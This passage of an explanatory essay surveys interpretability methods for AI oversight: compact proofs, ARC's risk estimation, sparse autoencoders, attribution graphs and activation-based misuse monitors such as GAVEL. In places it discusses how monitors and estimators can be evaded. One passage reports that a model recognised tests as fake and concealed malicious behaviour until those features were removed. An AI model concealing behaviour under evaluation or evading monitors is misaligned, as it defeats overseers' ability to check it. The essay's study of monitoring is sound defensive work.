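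Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a computation on the network's weights. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the result of the computation never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The computation makes up nearly all of the proof, so its number of arithmetic operations is a good measure of the proof's length.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every list and uses no interpretation. A second proof, called cubic, uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. This makes a list such as 10, 20, 50, 30 behave like a mixture of simpler lists, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. Each simpler list keeps the original's largest and last numbers and uses at most one other value. If the network is right on all the simpler lists, it is right on the original. The proof therefore varies three numbers instead of four and assumes the worst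 case for their order.

The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding about attention. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that the proof can treat them as one case, assuming each has the worst effect any of them could have, which leaves only two numbers that vary.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
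| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |

With a guarantee of 70.2 per cent, the proof could not settle the other lists, but the network may still get them right. Testing the network on a few thousand random lists would give a much better estimate of its accuracy. But the proofs bound each group of lists separately, so an overseer can work out a guarantee for lists from any other source, although it may fall to zero if the source mostly produces unsettled lists.

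The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer lists or a wider range of numbers. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 10^21 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent.

### Measuring how much a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table gives what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality, the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the interpretation were exactly right. Brute force uses no interpretation, so it needs a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million lists, about a billion values in all. The cubic proof needs about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000.

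To see whether this pattern holds more widely, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. These were the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. Strategies that left fewer dimensions unexplained generally gave shorter proofs, though Gross and colleagues call the correlation only suggestive.

Understanding the network can also tighten a guarantee without lengthening the proof much. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of (10 − y) + (y + z), which is 10 when y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1. Minimising the two brackets separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it lets y be 10 in the first bracket and 0 in the second. Someone who knows that the second bracket depends mostly on y can move its average over z, y + 0.5, into the first bracket. The first bracket then always equals 10.5 and the second becomes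 z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5, so the bound is 10. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9 per cent.

Across all the strategies, those that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues compare this to lossy compression, where a smaller file loses more information. Among proofs of the same type, however, networks that fitted the interpretation better got tighter guarantees. This trend was clearest for one group of strategies, where the fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation.

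### Why small errors ruin the guarantee

Ten errors of size e add up to 10e if they all have the same sign. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about √10 × e, or 3.2e. With a hundred errors, the figures are 100e and 10e. A proof has to use the larger figure unless someone can show why the errors cancel.

The attention head's scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very simple. One pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Keeping only the main pattern in each matrix and bounding the rest should take little computation, but the bound must allow for the leftovers, which could in principle reinforce one another when the matrices are multiplied. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee becomes worthless. Multiplying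 out the full matrices avoids the problem but requires the computation that the interpretation was supposed to save.

Deeper networks would probably make this worse, because each layer can amplify errors from the one before. If every layer could at most double an error, 20 layers could multiply it by about a million. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors stay small in practice. If they are right, an interpretation could be correct about everything that matters and still not lead to a useful proof.

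### Modular addition

The network that finds the largest number has no MLP layer, while most language models have many. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but could describe what the MLP did to the angles only by running it on every input.

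Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Each neuron responds to a + b with its own shift, φ, and acts like one rectangle in a sum that approximates the area under a curve. With infinitely many neurons, the score for a possible answer c would include

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The cosine on the right is largest when c is the correct answer.

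The sum over real neurons differs from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues proved, without running the network on every pair of numbers, that the difference is at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. As before, the bound is much larger than the actual difference because the proof adds up the errors as if they never cancelled, even though a rectangle that is too big often has a neighbour that is too small. Any bound below 100 per cent is some evidence for the interpretation, but a bound on the MLP's output doesn't guarantee how often the network gives the right answer.

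### Choosing between two explanations

Compact proofs can also help when researchers disagree about how a network works. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and a small network can learn to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as two given shuffles in a row. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) thought such networks multiply matrices that represent the shuffles. Stander and colleagues (2024) thought the neurons sort shuffles into classes called cosets. One such class contains all the shuffles that move a particular object to a particular place.

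Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third explanation that combines parts of the first two. They also wrote programs that turn an explanation into a guarantee. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores the next best one. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also give the correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, though it may be weaker.

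Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The coset explanation guaranteed only 0 per cent accuracy for all of them. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 networks, and took about a third as long as brute force. It was faster because an idealised network of this type treats every pair of shuffles alike, so one run can replace all 14,400.

The researchers' explanation also gave no guarantee for about half the networks. When they looked inside those networks, they found that many did work differently. The average guarantee for the 55 networks without this difference was 91.7 per cent. A failed proof can therefore reveal that researchers have misunderstood a network, which a plausible story about one network would not do.

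But failure doesn't show that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the coset pattern is present in all 100 networks, and they concede that their program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about what the explanation leaves unspecified. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations because such proofs account for several qualities of a good explanation at once.

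All three studies used networks with a single layer of attention or a single hidden layer. Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach will work for larger models. They argue that the main obstacle is understanding such models, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues, has made such estimates its main project. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It uses heuristic arguments, which treat events as independent until somebody points out a connection between them.

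In the network f, for example, each of the two hidden neurons is active half the time over the whole square. With no further information, a heuristic argument estimates that both are active a quarter of the time. But the two are never active together, and adding this fact to the argument corrects the estimate to zero. Without this fact, a proof would have to allow for any overlap from zero to half the time.

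Such arguments are attractive for oversight because they might estimate risks too small to measure by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that labels an AI system's output catastrophic only if three conditions are all true. Each is true for one in a million outputs. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that chance by testing would take about 10^18 runs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million.

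ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every network there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as N random runs could, in about the same computing time. In its simplest form, the accuracy requirement is

(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output) / N

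The algorithm must also reason from the network's structure. Suppose it runs a network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would estimate the average output to be near 1. ARC's algorithm is allowed to use those 100 results, but not to assume that other inputs give the same output unless the explanation provides a reason.

This requirement is weaker than it looks for rare events. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion and N is a million, the formula allows a squared error of about 10^−15. Guessing zero gives a squared error of 10^−18, well within the limit. A forum post, *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, makes the same point with a lock that opens for only one combination. ARC hopes an algorithm that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

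### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested two approaches to a simpler problem, estimating how often a model produces one particular token. One of them, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the output and then corrects its estimate for this bias. It will probably fail if those inputs are too hard to find.

The other approach records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one of which points towards the target token. It then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did, so the approach doesn't need to find an input that produces it.

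Combining the parts freely assumes that they are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose one part is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other is its square. They are uncorrelated, but the second is never 0 when the first is 1. The method would estimate that this combination occurs one time in nine. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, identifies the independence assumption as a source of bias. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the model's internals still beat plain sampling.

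### Better than sampling, before training

ARC's researchers then turned to simpler networks. Their strongest result so far, from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), concerns MLPs with random weights. Their algorithm starts with the averages, variances and correlations of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes them, without ever running the network. It also tracks some more complicated statistics of the same type.

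ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases, the algorithm matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was often slower in practice, because the team had not seriously tried to optimise the code for real hardware. It did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as N runs of the network, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent, whereas N random samples would usually include no such event.

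But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no learned mechanism to explain. Training can make particular complicated correlations important, and the algorithm has no way of selecting which ones to track. ARC hopes to build a list of them during training, and thinks the method must work on trained networks to have any practical use. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer.

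### What an estimate gives up

An estimate can be too low without any sign of the error in the calculation. If the three conditions in ARC's example had an unnoticed common cause, they might always occur together. The chance of a catastrophe would then be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A worst-case proof would have allowed for this possibility.

An overseer also loses the independent check that a proof allows, because ARC doesn't require its algorithm to verify the explanation it receives. ARC hopes to guarantee accuracy only on average over the random choices made in training, so the algorithm could still be inaccurate for a particular network. People couldn't judge the explanation by reading it either, because ARC expects it to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible.

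Still, worst-case reasoning often gives a guarantee of 0 per cent, which is useless, so an estimate that is usually close would be a real improvement for networks that nobody can verify. I think it would be most useful for deciding where to look for problems, and least convincing as the only evidence that a system is safe.

ARC wants to go further and train a system until its estimated risk of catastrophe is acceptably small. This relies much more heavily on the estimate, because training could lower it by producing a network whose risk the algorithm underestimates. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate even when a network is trained to lower its estimate, and nobody has yet built one for a trained language model.

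## The view that a partial description by sparse features is useful

Nobody has yet translated a whole language model into a program or proved much about how such a model behaves. Many researchers who study large language models directly aim only for a partial description. At each token, they want a short list of what the model is representing, such as "this is a medical question" or "this text is probably a test". They accept that the list leaves much of the computation undescribed.

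The best argument for this view is that an overseer can often act on a single fact. If the list of features shows that a model has recognised that it is being tested, developers should trust the test's result less, whatever else is happening inside the model. A feature's absence from the list is much weaker evidence, because the method may have failed to detect it, so a partial list is more useful for finding reasons to suspect a system than for clearing it.

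### More features than dimensions

Interpreting neurons one at a time rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered superposition as an explanation. If features are directions in the space of activations, a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. In small ReLU networks, these directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

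*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, shows five feature directions sharing a plane. They could point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart and labelled A to E in order. To check for a feature, the network multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A ReLU that ignores readings below 0.5 leaves only A, so two numbers can store five features as long as only one is present at a time.

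If A and C occur together, however, their sum points exactly along B. The reading for B is 0.62, while A and C get only 0.19 each, so the network registers B even though it is absent. A real model has thousands of dimensions and much more room, but superposition still works well only if few features are present at once.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these features from recorded activations. It turns an activation vector x into a long list z, with one entry per feature, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

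z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b) and x̂ = W_dec · z + c

The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training makes this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The squared distance penalises poor reconstructions, and the sum pushes most entries of z to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero entries and makes the reconstruction worse. Afterwards, a person or a language model names each feature by looking at texts on which it is active.

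A sparse autoencoder describes what a model has stored at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a sparse list of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

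### From "36+59=" to 95

The researchers then drew attribution graphs, each of which describes how the model produced one token on one prompt. The nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible answers. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its input. To make the sums exact, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at the values they had in the original run.

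For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph begins with features for each number's last digit and approximate size. Several calculations then run in parallel. In one, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" strengthens features for sums ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum and strengthen features for "about 92". A sum of about 92 that ends in 5 must be 95, and features for that combination raise the score of the token "95". Haiku therefore doesn't use the carry-the-1 method taught in schools.

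To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features inside the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, which is the right size and has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same pattern, reversing "ends in 9" should have given an answer ending in 2, like 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91, so they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the 98.

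The published diagram is a simplified version of the full graph. A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so software removes the less influential nodes and researchers group similar features by hand. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on a measure of how completely the graph accounts for its most important nodes, while one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so to make a general claim about arithmetic, an overseer would have to compare many graphs or study the connections between features directly.

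### What the error nodes stand for

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the transcoder as a replacement for every MLP layer of an 18-layer research model. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The match on ordinary text is probably higher, because they excluded easy cases by choosing prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. Even so, 50 per cent is low for a description meant to replace the model.

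The researchers correct for this in the graphs. For each prompt, they calculate the transcoder's error at each layer and token and add it back as an error node. The corrected version then gives exactly the model's output, but it would do so with any transcoder, however bad, so the agreement is not evidence for the features. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph shows that an unexplained remainder influenced the answer, but not what it represents or what caused it.

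The part of the computation that the features leave out is sometimes what an overseer most wants to know about. One prompt, with its capitals and letters scrambled, asked Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how Haiku had recognised the request. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual inputs like this one, which attackers have good reason to send.

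The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends where it does. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on option B but not to anything that picked out 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

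### How many bits a list of features takes

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) measure such descriptions by their length in bits. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, who receives the dictionary of features once and then a list of the active features and their strengths for each token.

Take an activation vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, which is 65,536 bits. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes it with 50 active features out of 16,384. At 8 bits each, the strengths take 400 bits. There are about 2^486 ways to choose 50 features from 16,384, so identifying the right set takes another 486 bits. The total is 886 bits, 74 times fewer than the original. (The simpler formula that Ayonrinde and colleagues use spends 14 bits on each feature's index and gives 1,100 bits. It's a little wasteful because it also records an order.)

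This count leaves out the dictionary, whose 16,384 directions, with 4,096 numbers each, take about 1.07 billion bits. Since each token saves about 64,650 bits, the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 16,600 tokens, which is very little text for a computer. The dictionary is a much bigger burden for a person, who can't understand the list without learning what the features stand for.

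The reconstruction error matters more. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 example, the features account for 93 per cent of the variance in the activations. If ours did equally well, the errors would be about a quarter of the size of the original activations. Writing them to the same precision would save only about two bits each, so they would take 4,096 × 14 = 57,344 bits. An exact description would therefore need about 58,000 bits, so nearly all of the saving comes from leaving out the error.

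Whether a partial description is acceptable depends on what the omitted part does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features reduced the model's ability to predict text to what it had been after 10 per cent of its training.

Minimising description length also corrects the tendency of autoencoders trained for sparsity to split independent features into combinations. Suppose that half of all images are red and half contain a square, independently. A dictionary with the features "red" and "square" has one active feature per image on average and needs 2 bits per image. Replacing these with "red only", "square only" and "both" reduces the average to 0.75 active features, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but the description length rises to 2.4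 bits when each feature is coded separately.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them, but each feature responded to only some of the prompts.

### Networks trained to be easier to describe

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the networks instead of the descriptions. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

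For each of 20 small tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

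Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and make the model fail, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. An overseer would hope for this sort of result, since reading a simplified network exposed a weakness in ordinary ones. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for brackets also depended on an average that shrinks as the text grows.

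However, the approach takes a lot of labor and compute. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and they have not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They report only preliminary results with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

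### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, without changing the network, so that the network needs only a few of them to process each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, in which every part was as big as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation required by using much smaller parts, each of which reads one direction from the incoming vector and writes one direction to the output. The first layer of the small network f is a single part of this type. It reads x1 − x2 and sends that value to one hidden node and its negative to the other.

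Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Because the parts consist of the model's own weights, the researchers could edit one by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

A decomposition can need only one part for each text and still reveal nothing about the network. For example, it could be a lookup table, with a separate part for every training text, built to give the right output on that text alone. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the parts rated unimportant for an input can be removed in any combination without changing the output. During training, an adversary searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

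Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition meets this requirement only in part. With just the important parts switched on, the model predicted text as well as the original did after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. Its output diverged from the original's by 0.83 when the adversary searched for 20 steps, and by 40 when it searched for 320. They argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

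The figure of 205 parts, like the figure of 886 bits, is incomplete. It excludes a separate network that predicts which parts matter for each input. That network's published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model has. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a short list of weights is only a stand-in for what they want, a short description of the computation.

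### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets its names from the model's own vocabulary. For each token, the method finds the direction in which a small change to the activations most raises that token's score, now or later in the text, on average over 1,000 prompts. If h is the activation vector at some layer, then apart from a rescaling step

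scores = U · J · h

where J is the average effect of a small change in h on the model's final vectors, and U is the model's own table for turning final vectors into token scores. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words, so nobody has to guess a name from examples.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. "Nine" and then "seven" rose to the top of the list in successive layers, though Sonnet wrote neither. In another, Sonnet had silently chosen a sport, soccer, and replacing the soccer direction with the rugby one made it report rugby. The most useful finding for overseers came from safety tests. The words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared on the list, and removing their directions could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed.

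Yet only about 25 of these words are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The model can also use information that never appears in the list. When a passage needed an adjective, Sonnet supplied one, but "adjective" appeared among the top words only when Sonnet was asked for the part of speech. A monitor that read these lists would see what the model is ready to put into words but could miss what it does automatically. The basic method also misses concepts that have no single token.

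### Names are hypotheses

Features are symbolic in that each is a separate item that can be named and listed. But unlike an automaton's state, which is either on or off, a feature can be active to different degrees, and its meaning may change with the strength of its activation. For example, one feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Anyone writing a rule over features therefore has to choose an activation threshold.

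A feature's name is a hypothesis about when the feature is active, and automatic names tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the automatic name will probably be just "Tom", and a test on the same data will give that name a perfect score. In an informal check of a sample of features, about half the names were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warned that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

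Broad labels also don't distinguish between features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82 per cent of features shared a label with at least one other. An overseer who reads "plural nouns" in a log can't tell which of the 101 was active, or whether the differences between them matter.

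Bad labels can distort research as well. For *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained a model to describe features and then examined the descriptions that an automatic judge had marked wrong. Poor labels in the answer key accounted for 43.5 per cent of these apparent failures, and real mistakes by the trained model for 27 per cent. (This doesn't mean that 43.5 per cent of all labels are poor, since it covers only the failures.)

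A label can also correctly describe when a neuron or feature is active and still be wrong about what it does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels. The paper tested individual neurons, which are usually harder to label than sparse features.

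People make such mistakes with sparse features too. From examples of text alone, Ameisen and colleagues concluded that a feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They corrected the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when the feature was active. A feature labeled "harmful request" can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every harmful request.

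## The view that rules over named internal states are enough

Some researchers pick a few internal states that matter for safety, name each one, and write short rules about them. They leave the rest of the network undescribed, because an overseer who wants to stop a language model from writing phishing emails doesn't need to know how it adds numbers.

With sparse autoencoders, training finds the features and people name them afterwards. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, object that these features may not include the concepts a safety policy is about. They name the concepts first, then train a detector to recognise them. Their rules look like ProbGuard's, but the predicates describe the model's internal states instead of a robot's location.

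Rules over named internal states are attractive mainly because a company can change its policy by editing a line of text, without retraining anything, and a reviewer can see which conditions set off an alarm and at which words. Rozenfeld and colleagues borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where organisations have long shared readable rules for recognising attacks.

### Monitors that remember the training data

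The first monitors of this kind were built for image classifiers, whose internal states had no names. A classifier assigns every picture to one of its classes, even a picture unlike anything in its training data, and its confidence does not reliably drop for such pictures. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) showed 10,000 pictures of clothes to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network gave some digit a probability of at least 95 per cent.

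Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, looked at the activations instead. After training a classifier, they ran the training images through it again. For each image it classified correctly, they recorded each neuron in a late layer as 1 if it was active and 0 if it was not. Their monitor stores these patterns separately for each class. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern doesn't match any stored for the predicted class.

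Requiring an exact match causes too many alarms, so the monitor can tolerate a few differences. If the stored pattern is 001, a tolerance of one also allows 101, 011 and 000. The results for handwritten digits show what this costs. (The last column follows from the other two and the network's error rate of 1.19 per cent.)

| Differences tolerated | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were real errors | Errors that raised an alarm |
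|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

With a tolerance of two, about two thirds of the alarms were still false, and the monitor missed five out of six errors. On stop signs at the highest tolerance, 54.54 per cent of alarms were for real errors. But the published percentages match a sample of 240 images, so that figure probably represents six errors among eleven alarms.

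Cheng and colleagues point out that every alarm is genuine in the sense that no similar enough pattern occurred for that class in training. The network can still classify an unfamiliar image correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

### Putting activations in boxes

An on/off pattern doesn't show how strongly each neuron is active. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron for each class. These ranges form a rectangle for two neurons and a higher-dimensional box for more.

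In their worked example, five training inputs from one class give these activations:

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

The box therefore runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. Suppose the network assigns three new inputs to this class.

| Activations of the new input | Monitor with one box | Monitor with two boxes |
|---|---|---|
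| (0.20, 0.35) | Alarm | Alarm |
| (0.04, 0.39) | No alarm | Alarm |
| (0.03, 0.31) | No alarm | No alarm |

The first input is outside the box because 0.20 is far above 0.04. Both activations of the second input are within their ranges, but the combination never occurred in training, where the second neuron went above 0.33 only when the first was at 0. Like the interval bounds for the small network f, the box does not capture how the neurons vary together.

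To fix this, Henzinger and colleagues group similar activations first and then draw a box around each group. In this example, one box could hold the three inputs with a first activation of 0, and another could hold the remaining two, whose activations range from 0.02 to 0.04 and from 0.30 to 0.33. The second new input is outside both boxes, so it raises an alarm.

The third input is inside a box even if it is a picture of something the network was never trained on. The monitor can't detect this because it stores only the box, not the inputs. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running a different kind of monitor alongside it.

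Henzinger and colleagues tested the method by training classifiers on some of the classes in four image collections and treating the other classes as new. Checking an image took less than a millisecond, but the boxes needed plenty of data. The traffic-sign collection had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they had to use coarser groups and enlarge the boxes by 10 per cent.

Both monitors detect only what is unfamiliar, so they are of limited use against phishing. A language model has probably seen many phishing emails in training, so its activations while writing one may be familiar. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and found the same imbalance across the field, with methods for detecting falling accuracy or changing data much more mature than methods for monitoring responsible use.

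### Twenty-three cognitive elements

GAVEL gives internal states names that a policy can mention. Rozenfeld and colleagues call them cognitive elements, and their prototype has 23.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directives to the user | 7 | Click or enter, provide or give, go somewhere |
| Tasks | 3 | Create content, build trust, write a database query |
| Behaviour | 6 | Threaten, pose as a human, agree uncritically |
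| Topics | 7 | Taxation, personal information, payment tools |

To train a detector for an element, the researchers need examples of the model's activations while that element is present. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts for each element, such as threatening sentences for "threaten". Feeding these texts to the monitored model produced activations that were only weakly related to the element. The researchers therefore give the model a related task. For "threaten", they tell it to think about making threats while revising a threatening sentence, and they record its activations as it writes the revision. They use the outputs of the attention heads in the middle and later layers, which worked better than the MLP outputs.

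The detector is a small recurrent network that takes these activations as input and gives each token 23 separate probabilities. One token can count both as posing as a human and as discussing payment. Every training example has only one label, yet 54 per cent of the misuse conversations that GAVEL detected contained tokens labelled with several elements. So the detector can report combinations it was never trained on, although this figure doesn't measure how often all the labels were right.

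An element counts as present if its probability passes a threshold at any token in a chosen stretch of the conversation. In the experiments, this was usually the whole conversation. This gives 23 true or false values, which the rules combine with AND, OR and NOT.

### The phishing rule

The rule for phishing is:

```
alarm if create content
     AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)
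```

Suppose a user asks for an email that pretends to come from a bank, and every element has a threshold of 0.5. The detector's highest probabilities for each part of the email are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Part of the email | Create content | Click or enter | Provide or give | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your account is locked." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Click the link below" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
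| "and confirm your date of birth." | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

After the first part, only "create content" is true. At least one element in the brackets must also be true, and none is, so the monitor raises no alarm. In the second part, "click or enter" becomes true, and the monitor can stop the model before it writes the request for the date of birth. The reviewer sees the rule, the two elements that satisfied it and the words at which they became true.

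Because the rule is so short, a reader can also find mistakes in it that nobody could find by reading a classifier's weights. For example, the paper's formula for the rule includes "provide or give", but its version in words has "grant", which is a different element.

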